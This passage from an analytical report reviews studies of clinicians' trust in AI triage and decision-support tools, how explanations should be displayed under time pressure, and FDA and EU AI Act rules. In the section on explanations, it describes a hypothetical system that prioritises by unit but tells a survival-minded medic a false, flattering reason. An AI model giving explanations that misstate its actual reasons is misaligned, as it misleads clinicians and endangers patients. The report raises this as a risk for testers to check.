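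Part of the effect of agreement may come from the questionnaire itself. Its statements covered both how trustworthy the decision-maker was and how well it matched the participant's own approach. A participant who has just seen it make the same choice she did will agree that it matches her approach, even if she trusts it no more than before.

Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the greatest effect when participants already agreed with the AI, and that explanations therefore reinforce trust but don't create it. Their regression doesn't support this. Its two interaction terms measure whether the effect of an explanation differs depending on whether the participant and the AI made the same choice or opposite ones, and neither is close to significant (p = .89 for displayed explanations and .36 for missing ones).

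On the contrary, removing an explanation seems to have lowered trust more when people disagreed with the AI than when they agreed. The odds ratio of 0.64 for missing explanations applies only to opposite choices, because these are the regression's baseline. For same choices, multiplying it by the interaction term of 1.41 gives about 0.90.

Percentages make the pattern easier to see. Suppose that 40% of ratings were favourable when the decision-maker made the opposite choice and the explanation was behind a button. The published odds ratios then imply the following:

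| Explanation | Favourable ratings after an opposite choice | Favourable ratings after the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a button | 40% (assumed) | 55% |
| Displayed | 39% | 55% |
| None | 30% | 53% |

In the pilot, omitting the explanation lowered the result by about nine percentage points when the system and the participant made opposite choices, and by about two when they made the same choice. These differences are too uncertain to show whether agreement changes the effect of an explanation, so they don't establish the reverse of Smith and colleagues' claim. The plausible range for the estimate of 1.41 is about 0.7 to 2.9, and any value below 1 would mean that omitting the explanation mattered more when people agreed with the system.

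The claim may come from a separate set of correlations between agreement and trust. Among the 218 people recruited through Reddit, the correlation was 0.177 with explanations displayed and 0.122 without, which fits the claim. Among the 45 recruited through Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, it was slightly lower with explanations (0.248) than without (0.266), which does not fit. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Smith and colleagues also report no clear support for their hypothesis that trust would be highest when people both agreed with the system and saw an explanation.

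Trust was almost the same whether the explanation was displayed or hidden behind a button. Smith and colleagues don't report how many people pressed the button. If few did, merely knowing that an explanation was available may have reassured the rest, which would be a poor basis for trust.

Even a clear increase in trust after disagreement would be hard to interpret. An explanation might show a medic something she had missed, or it might lead her to abandon a sound choice. The pilot can't distinguish these cases, because the scenarios had no right answers and the researchers didn't ask anyone to delegate or reconsider. Smith and colleagues chose people without triage experience to see how trust forms without expertise. Combat medics could react differently, as doctors did in the skin-image experiments.

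### Trusting a system that shares one's mistakes

A medic who trusts a system because it decides as she does can trust it even when its decisions are bad. This is dangerous when a decision has a right answer.

Suppose a medic makes 100 decisions about whether to decompress a casualty's chest, and 80 are right. System A is also right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. System B copies her decision 90% of the time, whether she is right or wrong.

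| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the medic | 68 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Gives the right answer | 80 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Contradicts her when she is wrong | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Contradicts her when she is right | 16 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

A medic who judges the systems by how closely their decisions match her own will prefer system B, although it is less accurate and disagrees with only two of her 20 mistakes. System A disagrees with more of her right answers, so she would need a way to tell when it is right. But system B rarely disagrees with her, and each time it repeats one of her mistakes, she may take the agreement as confirmation.

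*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that systems designed to serve human goals will often have to estimate how much people overtrust them and counteract that overtrust. The argument draws on the authors' experiments with grave decisions. In triage, a system might do this by warning the medic when its recommendation depends on a preference copied from her, so that she doesn't mistake its agreement with her for independent support.

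Explanations could make the problem worse if designers tailor them to the user. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations matched to people's own criteria can steer their decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. For example, a system might send a casualty first because of his unit, but tell a medic who cares most about survival that he has the best chance of surviving. She would see her own reasoning on the screen and might have no cause to question it. A designer can match an explanation to a medic's priorities much more easily than the decision, so a tester should check that the explanation gives the system's actual reason for its decision.

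Two of the four attributes in the military evaluation were merit and affiliation, so a medic who favours her own unit could trust the aligned system more because it favours that unit too. This would count as a success in the overall correlation between alignment and trust, although neither the medic nor the system should act on that preference. In *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, McVay and de Visser (2025) write that evaluators need to establish whether aligned systems are better as well as more trusted. Trust ratings and delegation choices address only whether they are more trusted.

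### When agreement is the right standard

The helicopter decision has no agreed right answer, so there may be no better standard than agreement with the medic. A medic who is busy with a third casualty and lets a system decide may want it to do what she would have done. Similarly, when people choose someone to make medical decisions for them in case they become unconscious, many would pick a relative who knows their wishes over a stranger who knows more medicine. On this view, medics are right to trust an aligned system more, and the evaluation shows that they do, though only weakly.

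The argument applies only to the part of a decision that depends on priorities. Suppose the medic and the system both give the seat to the second casualty because they estimate the first man's chance of surviving surgery at 20%. If half of men with his injuries actually survive, the medic and the system share a factual error that hospital records could correct. A measure that compares only their choices can't distinguish this error from a shared priority.

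A designer can keep the two apart by letting the medic's profile determine how the system weighs survival against urgency, but never the survival estimates, which should come from patient data and be checked against outcomes. The explanation should also show the estimate and the priority separately. The medic can then question a claim such as "Chance with surgery: 20%" and see from "you prefer the better chance of survival" which of her preferences the system has applied.

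Herrmann and colleagues show that better information or more options can outweigh misalignment, so similarity isn't the only reason to delegate, even when only priorities are at stake. A system with the information that a second helicopter is ten minutes away might serve the medic's aims better than one that copies her priorities perfectly but lacks that information, and she would then pick the wrong system if she chose by similarity alone.

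It is also unclear why the medic's agreement should settle the matter, since the casualties bear the consequences. An army or a health service may want every medic to apply the same priorities, so that a casualty's chances don't depend on who reaches him first. It would then have to align the system with its policy, even if that made some medics trust the system less. Matching the system to each medic makes more sense where the policy deliberately leaves the choice to her.

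If alignment explains about 5% of the variation in medics' trust, a high trust rating is weak evidence that a system shares a medic's priorities. A buyer who wants a system that decides as its medics do should compare the system's decisions with theirs directly. A researcher could test whether similarity also conceals errors by varying whether a system shares the medics' priorities and whether its survival estimates are accurate or clearly wrong. If medics delegated to the like-minded system as often when its estimates were wrong as when they were accurate, alignment would be making them less safe.

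## Presenting an explanation when there is little time

Clinicians can question a system's estimates or priorities only if they have time to look at them. A doctor in intensive care may have a minute or two, but a medic at a disaster may have a few seconds, so designers must decide which reasons to show immediately, which to keep for later and which to leave out.

### How many words a medic can read

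START takes 30 to 60 seconds per casualty. Another scheme took a little over half a minute in *Evaluation of a novel algorithm for primary mass casualty triage by paramedics*, a trial with dummies, and would average about 25 seconds if 60% of casualties had minor injuries.

The much shorter times in *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) are the time for the whole scene divided by its 37 casualties, although at least ten responders were working in parallel. The paper reports 10.2 seconds per casualty for a new British tool and 40.5 seconds for an older one. In the five runs where a team of ten used only the new tool, the scene took 384 seconds on average. Each responder had an average of 3.7 casualties and so spent about 104 seconds on each, including walking, tagging and urgent treatment such as tourniquets.

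Suppose a medic has 25 seconds to assess a casualty and can spend five of them reading a screen. Adults read roughly four words a second in comfortable conditions, so the medic could read about 20 words. Noise, poor light and interruptions could easily halve that.

This rules out most of the explanations described so far. A 100-word rationale would take 25 seconds to read, as long as the whole assessment. A chart of ten inputs gives the medic at least 20 labels and numbers to read before she compares any of them with the patient. She has no time for a reasoning trace or a set of guideline passages.

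Slower triage also delays treatment. When Park and colleagues' teams used the new tool, the last casualty who needed a life-saving treatment received it after 158 to 416 seconds, compared with 1,377 seconds in the only run with the older tool alone. That run came first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The new tool was about as accurate as the older one, with 80.3% of casualties in the right category compared with 79.3%.

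### An experiment at the pace of a trauma team

Hospital trauma teams have slightly more time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI support with 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers from six American health systems. Each participant heard recorded reports on 12 injured children, based on real and mostly borderline cases. The recordings lasted 91 seconds on average. Participants had until 30 seconds after each recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery.

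For three children, participants had no AI support. For another three, a display collected the findings as they came up in the recording and highlighted abnormal readings. For the remaining six, the display also gave a risk level and a recommendation for each treatment once the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

| Support | Correct answers among those settled during the recording | Correct answers among those settled afterwards | Odds of a correct decision compared with no AI |
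|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% | – |
| Information only | 55% | 65% | 1.26 times (plausible range 0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 times (1.21 to 2.70) |

Participants did better with both information and a recommendation than with no AI. The results for information alone were too uncertain to show whether it differed from either of the other conditions. Neither display measurably changed how long participants took to decide.

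The recommendation can't explain the whole gain, because it appeared only after the recording, and answers participants had settled on before then were already more accurate in that condition (64%). That figure leaves out wrong answers that participants later corrected, but including the answers they reported switching lowers it only to about 61%. In 134 of the 408 decisions, participants had moved on before the recommendation appeared. Participants in that condition may have listened more carefully because they expected the AI to check them, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

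The published counts also give a RAIR and an RSR for people who answered before seeing the recommendation. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in 15 of 66 cases, a RAIR of 23%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 cases, an RSR of 94%. Like the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, they resisted bad advice well but ignored most of the good advice.

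Wrong recommendations can still do harm. Participants who saw a wrong one gave the right final answer in 36 of 71 cases (51%), compared with 132 of 203 (65%) for those who saw a correct one. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant effect of correctness, but their test included people who had moved on before seeing any recommendation.

Participants ranked both displays as more effective than no support and preferred the version with recommendations to no AI. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, while 12 had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgical resident expected to be more afraid of going against the AI in a real emergency.

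The display showed only the findings the team had collected, so it could mislead medics by leaving out what was still unknown. Few participants worried about the collected information, and one expected it to be "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues suggest highlighting what is missing. In triage, "back not examined" takes less than a second to read and could stop a medic from treating an incomplete assessment as reassuring.

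### Sharing triage with an agent during a pandemic

A designer can also save time by giving the medic fewer decisions. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, 2025) compares three ways of dividing the work. The researchers ran the experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to turn COVID-19 patients away.

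Twenty-one people with no medical background played a physician who had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Participants first worked alone, then tried three arrangements in random order:

- *Adviser*: the agent showed statistics from earlier patients and recommended a destination, and the participant decided.
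- *Divided patients*: the participant assigned some patients to the agent. If the agent couldn't give a patient the level of care it preferred, it alerted the participant, who could take the patient back. It also handed back patients whose triage scores were close.
- *Autonomous agent*: the agent sorted every patient, using the guidelines and the participant's answers to questions about age, gender, marital status and profession.

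Participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, although the study's abstract suggests that they had more control in the first two. They were also about equally content with the decisions afterwards. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. One question was a poor measure of control because it asked whether care had been well distributed, and a participant could agree even if the agent had done all the work.

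The teams' decisions differed more clearly between conditions. Van den Bosch and colleagues checked each decision against ethical guidelines, as interpreted by an experienced ambulance nurse. Compliance was highest when participants and the agent divided the patients, and second highest with the adviser. The autonomous agent did no better than participants working alone. More simulated patients survived when participants had the adviser or divided the patients with the agent than in the other two conditions.

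Participants felt the least moral burden when the agent decided everything, but they liked that arrangement least, and several said they felt less involved. So people can feel less burdened by a difficult decision without having more control over it. A hospital that surveyed its clinicians only about stress might choose the arrangement with the worst results.

The autonomous agent's poor results may come from its simple rules more than from its autonomy. It scored each patient and gave out the best available bed, without saving any for later arrivals. Some participants planned ahead by sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to keep an intensive care bed free, and a better agent could do the same. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may also have helped participants in the later rounds.

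A third measure was meant to show whether decisions followed participants' personal values, but its scores were close to zero in every arrangement, even when the agent's formula included those values. Van den Bosch and colleagues think their direct questions were too shallow to reveal what people would value in a real dilemma. Designers should therefore be wary of building a decision profile from a few yes-or-no answers.

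The experiment's most useful idea for a medic with little time is having the system hand the close cases back to her. She could read an explanation for four difficult casualties but not for 40. This works only if the system recognises which cases are difficult, and a system that is confidently wrong wouldn't hand back the ones she most needs to see. Participants also said they hadn't felt much time pressure, so the experiment can't show how well this would work in a real rush.

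### A confidence figure or one deciding reason

In a survey for the trauma display, 15 of 19 physicians wanted a probability, while only three wanted to know how well the model performed overall. But some physicians whom Mastrianni and colleagues later interviewed found risk levels hard to act on, and one asked of a medium risk, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

A confidence figure can be least useful when the medic and the system disagree. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases and shows 90% confidence in every case. It agrees with the medic in 80 cases, and both are right in 78 of those. In the other 20 cases they disagree, and the system is right in 12, so the medic sees "90%" when the true chance is 60%.

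Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed this problem among 23 expert trivia players who competed alongside AI teammates. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. On one question, an AI gave a wrong answer with 93% confidence while another gave the right one with 87%. The models are now old and trivia differs from triage, but the result is a good reason to test a confidence figure separately on cases where the clinician and the AI disagree.

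A single deciding reason can be more useful if the medic can verify it at a glance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. The medic can check "Wound below left ribs" by looking, but to check "High risk of deterioration" she would have to assess the whole patient again.

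In Gor and colleagues' study, explanations that cited specific clues in the question also helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. However, the features players tended to trust, such as quotations, weren't the ones that predicted a correct answer. A single true reason can persuade a medic to accept a bad recommendation, especially if the screen has no room for the reason against it. No emergency-care experiment described here compared giving one reason with giving none, so a buyer should treat the format as promising but unproven.

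According to *SimClinician* (2025), clinicians override advice at different rates depending on whether it is categorical or expressed as a probability. The paper also cites evidence that physicians under heavy mental load reject algorithmic advice more often. A tester therefore needs to use the exact words of the final display and keep participants as busy as they would be at work.

### Evidence for and against each option

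In 2023, Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, which helps people test their own hypotheses by showing them the evidence for and against each one. A medic deciding between red and yellow would see the case for and against each colour. This suits the way doctors test a diagnosis, and because the system doesn't begin by recommending an answer, they have no single answer to copy.

Presenting evidence for and against each option also takes more reading. Two options, with two six-word reasons for each and two against, come to 48 words, which take 12 seconds to read in good conditions. When Mastrianni and colleagues designed the trauma display, they drew versions that separated the evidence for and against a treatment. Six of the nine physicians they interviewed preferred versions that highlighted abnormal readings and changes over time.

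Doctors with more time haven't clearly benefited from seeing several options either. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians reviewed up to six difficult sepsis cases. They saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician had no AI for one case. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

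| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians made better choices when shown a single recommendation than when shown options to avoid. They also did better than with options to consider or with no AI, but those differences could be due to chance. Physicians did surprisingly well with the single recommendation, given that it was usually not the best choice. When it was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by following the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors. These neighbouring choices were much more likely to be top-rated than choices further from the recommendation.

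Physicians also relied too much on some of the advice. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended 18.8 percentage points more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. When the AI showed treatments to avoid, some physicians rejected good ones that it had wrongly marked as risky.

Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation let physicians focus more on the patient. Several physicians found conflicting options frustrating or confusing, and 23 wanted to be told what to do rather than what to avoid. But the study didn't directly test Miller's idea, because the formats differed in more than simplicity and none listed the evidence for and against each treatment. Physicians also took a median of 106 seconds per case, far longer than a medic has at a disaster.

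### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can make the medic commit to an answer before the system shows its own. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but often found the most effective ones frustrating.

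Withholding the advice until people have answered can also make them reject good recommendations. Mastrianni and colleagues describe three earlier experiments on time pressure with non-expert participants. When an AI prediction came first, people with less time were less likely to reject a wrong one. When the advice came after their own answer, people with less time were less likely to accept it. So people in a hurry seem to stay with whatever answer came first. In the third experiment, advice at the start led to faster decisions under time pressure, with similar accuracy.

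The trauma participants usually answered while the recording was still playing, so they often committed to a decision without being asked to. Their RAIR of 23% and RSR of 94% fit the earlier pattern. But forcing doesn't always protect people from bad advice. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, especially among people who didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

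In mass-casualty triage, having the medic decide before she sees the AI's recommendation need not take extra time, because she tags the casualty anyway. The system could then interrupt only if it disagreed with her tag. She would have less to read, but she might take silence as confirmation. In Gor and colleagues' tournament, teams saw answers from two AIs. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other was right, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. A tester should therefore count the cases in which the medic chooses the wrong tag and the system stays silent because it agrees.

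Committing to an answer first is also dangerous when a wrong answer could cause harm before it is corrected. A medic who has given a bleeding casualty a green tag and moved on may be 20 metres away when the warning appears. For a few urgent signs, such as a wound that needs a tourniquet, it makes more sense to alert her immediately.

### Reasons available on request

Putting the reasons behind a button keeps the first screen short. Sivaraman and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a similar design that shows the most direct information first and lets the user open more.

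The main weakness of putting an explanation behind a button is that people may never open it. The British clinicians who decided on antibiotics seldom used their explanations, and in the DARPA pilot, trust was about the same whether an explanation was displayed or behind a button. A medic in gloves, with one hand on a wound, is even less likely to press a button. Anything that could reveal a dangerous error therefore belongs on the first screen. The button can open details that help with a close decision, such as the time of each reading or the case for the other option.

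### Explaining before and after the emergency

Ambulance crews already do much of their explaining outside emergencies. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians in mid-2025. Nine said that people under stress don't rise to the occasion and that, in one clinician's words, "we all fall to the level of our training". Others described tunnel vision, where focusing on the urgent problem makes them miss other information.

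One paramedic said that if a partner suddenly changes approach, "you don't have to know why" and can work it out later. Partners can do this because they share training and often know how each other works. A medic has no such history with a new AI system, so it is reasonable to ask her to follow it now and learn the reason later only if she has practised with it.

Training could cover what the system measures, what it can't observe and the kinds of casualty it gets wrong. Crews also have a few minutes on the way to a call, which one paramedic uses to look up protocols. The system could warn them then that it is unreliable for children or in extreme cold.

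Some indirect evidence suggests that practice helps. In Gor and colleagues' study, trivia teams' error rate on questions they answered with AI fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. But the teams were slow to stop a failing AI from answering by itself. When they did stop one, they did so later than was best 73% of the time. Medics should therefore practise with a system that fails, so that they learn to recognise failure before it can hurt anyone.

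Drills could sometimes show the evidence without the AI's recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people making decisions about nutrition learned from explanations alone, but learned nothing when the AI gave its recommendation after they had decided. Neither that experiment nor the trivia tournament tested medics, so an army or ambulance service would have to check whether its own staff would benefit.

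After the emergency, reviewers have time to read the full trace, the sources and the calculations. They shouldn't have to rely on the medic's memory of what she saw. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but recalled the case less well. The system should record what was on the screen, when it appeared and what the medic did next.

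A later review can't help a casualty whose treatment went wrong, and a reviewer who knows the outcome may find a warning sign more obvious than it was at the time. Leaving the full explanation until after the emergency is therefore safe only if the medic can still make a quick check at the scene.

### One casualty and three displays

A man of about 40 has a stab wound below his left ribs after an attack at a railway station. He walks over to the medic and talks normally. A medic using START would tag him green because he can walk, but an AI system that reads a sensor on his finger recommends red.

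Park and colleagues cite an analysis that found this kind of error in the Paris attacks, where patients with penetrating wounds to the trunk were typically undertriaged. The medic needs to know why the system disagrees with a rule she trusts. These hypothetical displays give the same recommendation at different lengths.

| Time available | What the display shows | What the medic or reviewer can check |
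|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | **RED.** Stab wound below left ribs. Pulse rising. | Whether the wound is there, and whether his pulse feels fast |
| 30 seconds | **RED, not green.** *For:* wound may have reached the spleen; pulse 92 to 124 in six minutes. *Against:* walking, talking, breathing normally. *Missing:* blood pressure; back not examined. *Would be yellow if pulse had stayed at 92.* | The pulse against her own count, his back for a second wound, and which reading the colour depends on |
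| After the event | The screens as shown, every reading with its time, the model version, the sources used, the medic's decision and the surgeon's findings | Whether the readings were right, whether the stated reasons affected the advice, and how often similar advice has been right |

The first display has eight words. If the medic sees no wound, she can reject the advice at once, because the system may have confused two casualties. If she finds the wound and feels a fast pulse, she has confirmed the facts behind the advice, but she has to rely on her training to judge whether they justify a red tag. The display has no confidence figure, because she couldn't check one and it might be wrong in this kind of disagreement.

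The second display has about 40 words, which leaves her roughly 20 seconds to act after reading it. She could count his pulse for 15 seconds and compare it with the sensor's reading. If she gets a rate of 90 beats per minute, the sensor may have slipped, and the last line shows that the colour depended on that reading. She still has to decide whether a stab wound in that place is reason enough to send him first. The evidence against red also matters, since another casualty may need the same ambulance.

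Afterwards, a reviewer can run the case again without the rise in pulse. If the system still recommends red, the last line of the 30-second display was false, and a medic who downgraded the man because of that line would have been misled. The reviewer can also count how many of the walking casualties whom the system marked red for a trunk wound were bleeding internally. The instructor can give medics that number at the next training session.

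## What regulators require clinicians to be shown

The eight-word display for the man at the railway station gives the medic two facts to check, his wound and his pulse. A regulator might want her to see much more, or might decide that no display could give her a fair chance to check the advice. In American law, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends on whether a clinician can review its recommendations. European law requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

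### The American exemption for software that clinicians can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system.
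2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion is a condition for exemption from device regulation, so not every medical AI system has to meet it. A company that can't or won't show the basis for its software's recommendations can still sell the software as a device if it meets the device requirements.

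FDA recommends that, to satisfy the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, intended users and patients, and required inputs. It should also describe in plain language how the method works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. For each patient, the output should include the relevant facts and flag missing or corrupted readings. FDA also recommends putting the most important information first, with further detail available, to avoid overloading the reader.

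In two of its examples, a program's classification depends on the doctor's access to the evidence. A program that ranks cancer drugs by searching clinical studies can qualify because the doctor gets the full reports and can see which studies best match her patient. A program that ranks depression treatments in much the same way remains a device because it provides neither the reports nor a way to see which studies fit best. Neither classification depends on whether a doctor who read the reports would notice a bad ranking.

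### How the 2026 guidance treats urgent decisions

FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, citing a single conference paper from 2004. In the experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, however, people in a hurry tended to stay with whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

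The 2022 guidance excluded time-critical uses under the third criterion, as JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* shows. FDA dropped that exclusion on 6 January 2026, then issued a corrected version on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to it. Urgency and automation still count under the fourth criterion. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* is therefore mistaken about urgent software when it concludes that FDA, by walking back these two factors, has expanded what software can do without becoming a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is closer to the text in finding no fundamental deregulatory shift.

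The revision relaxed the rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. This is consistent with the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, in which doctors chose at least as well with one recommendation as with several options.

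FDA's examples do not extend this leniency to emergencies. It covers a program that directs patients with chronic low back pain to physiotherapy or a surgeon, but one that does the same for acute back pain after an injury remains a device. It also covers a program that predicts the risk of death in the 90 days after a lung transplant, but not one that uses near real-time readings to predict death in hospital and guide immediate treatment.

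### Applying the test to a triage recommender

Suppose a company sells two versions of the system that marked the stabbed man red. One continuously reads a sensor on his finger. The other uses single readings and a wound description that the medic types in.

| Criterion | Version with a sensor | Version with typed readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Fails, because repeated pulse readings form a pattern | Meets it |
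| 2. Medical information | Fails for the same reason | Meets it |
| 3. Supports a professional's decision | Probably fails, because one colour is a specific output | Probably fails for the same reason |
| 4. Independent review | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Fails for the same reason |

Both versions are therefore devices, and a better explanation wouldn't change that. FDA describes a similar program for stroke triage, which uses a radiologist's written findings and other information from admission to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The program doesn't analyse images, but it is still a device because its output is specific and time-critical. An app for bystanders would not qualify for the exemption either, because the exemption covers only software for licensed, registered or certified professionals.

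An emergency department tool is slightly harder to classify, because FDA doesn't say how many minutes make a decision time-critical. A nurse choosing between ESI levels 4 and 5 may have time to read a guideline. But the same tool also has to catch the level 2 patient who only looks stable, so a company would struggle to argue that the tool isn't used for time-critical decisions.

### What the European Union requires

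The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and Annex III lists many of the uses that qualify. Point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending help, along with "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A tool that recommends a triage level to a nurse in a Madrid hospital would therefore normally count as high-risk.

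The Act has an exception for listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task. It doesn't cover systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to predict their health, so a triage recommender probably can't use it. Companies also might not avoid the high-risk classification by making triage part of a larger product. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would make an entire system high-risk if one module had a listed use.

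Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make it transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could be dangerous. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly require the system to show a reason with every recommendation.

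Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to enable the person overseeing the system to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, remain aware of automation bias, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A vendor and a hospital might meet many of these requirements with clear instructions, a training course and an override button. None of the three articles expressly requires anyone to measure whether nurses override the advice when it is wrong.

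Article 86 gives patients a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on a listed system's output significantly affects a person and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a nurse follows the tool and sends a woman with chest pain back to the waiting room, where she has a heart attack. If the woman asks for an explanation on these grounds, the hospital must tell her what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision.

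The woman can use that explanation to complain or challenge what happened, but it comes too late to help the nurse. It also needs different content. "Pulse normal, no previous heart disease" might help the nurse check the advice, but the woman would also want to know whether the nurse overrode it and what the hospital's rules were. The hospital can answer only if it recorded the advice and what the nurse did.

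### European dates and medical-device law

Many triage tools will also be high-risk by a second route. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* explains that an AI system is high-risk if it falls under certain product laws and needs an assessment by an outside body. European medical-device law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Patients do not have the Article 86 right if a tool is high-risk only by this route, because that right is limited to uses in Annex III.

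In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Validaitor, an AI compliance company, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for emergency triage under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. A company whose triage tool falls under both should prepare for the earlier date, because the Annex III listing alone makes the tool high-risk. Medical-device law already applies.

### Military systems

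Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems that companies supply, or armed forces use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army medic can't rely on the Act. The exclusion depends on the purpose. If an army used its triage system to treat civilians after an earthquake, that use would fall within the Act. So would a product that a company sold to both armies and ambulance services.

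American device law has no equivalent blanket exclusion. A 2017 law, Public Law 115-92, lets the Defense Department ask FDA to speed up development and review of medical products for the armed forces, which implies that those products need review.

Where the AI Act doesn't apply, European forces must still follow national law and the law of war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention limits the reasons for treating one casualty before another, but it doesn't specify what a medic must see on a screen. NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for systems that people can understand and trace, but they don't give medics a right to an explanation. An army that wants its medics to get explanations should require them in the contract, including what the display must show and how the supplier will test it.

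### Whether clinicians catch the errors they can review

Both legal systems rely, to different degrees, on the assumption that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can catch its errors. The lawyers Evans and Ossorio questioned this early on, asking in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) whether such software can present the basis for its recommendations in terms a doctor can understand. The ethical and legal literature on emergency AI has done little to test the assumption. Of the 33 papers that Lim and colleagues reviewed, 23 were mainly reviews or theory, seven examined people's views, and three presented models or statistical analyses.

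Some experiments support the assumption. Physicians using CORA mostly resisted its wrong answers when they found no support in the sources, and the sleep scorers did better when they could compare the AI's reasons with the signals. Both groups had evidence to examine, the training to judge it and enough time.

But those conditions don't guarantee success. The same physicians had to rate every passage, which is more review than FDA's fourth criterion requires, yet they often gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Jabbour and colleagues' revealing heat maps didn't help clinicians as a group. The British clinicians who made antibiotic decisions seldom used the explanations they were given, and a rule about what software makes available can't make clinicians use it.

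FDA is right to doubt that anyone can review a recommendation in an emergency, but it would be wrong to infer that a doctor with enough time will find the mistake. Article 14 has a similar weakness, because the AI-literacy study that Chanda and colleagues mention suggests that knowing about automation bias may not prevent it.

Regulators still have good reason to require companies to disclose the basis for advice. Without seeing the inputs, a nurse can't notice that the tool has used another patient's blood pressure, and an investigator needs the same information later. Disclosure is also much cheaper than a trial, which matters for a program that only warns about drug interactions. But these reasons don't show that disclosure makes wrong advice safe.

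### What a regulator could require instead

A regulator could require companies to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice. The FDA already accepts that some developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. For a triage tool, such a test could measure how often nurses accept a wrong recommendation to let a patient wait, with and without the explanation.

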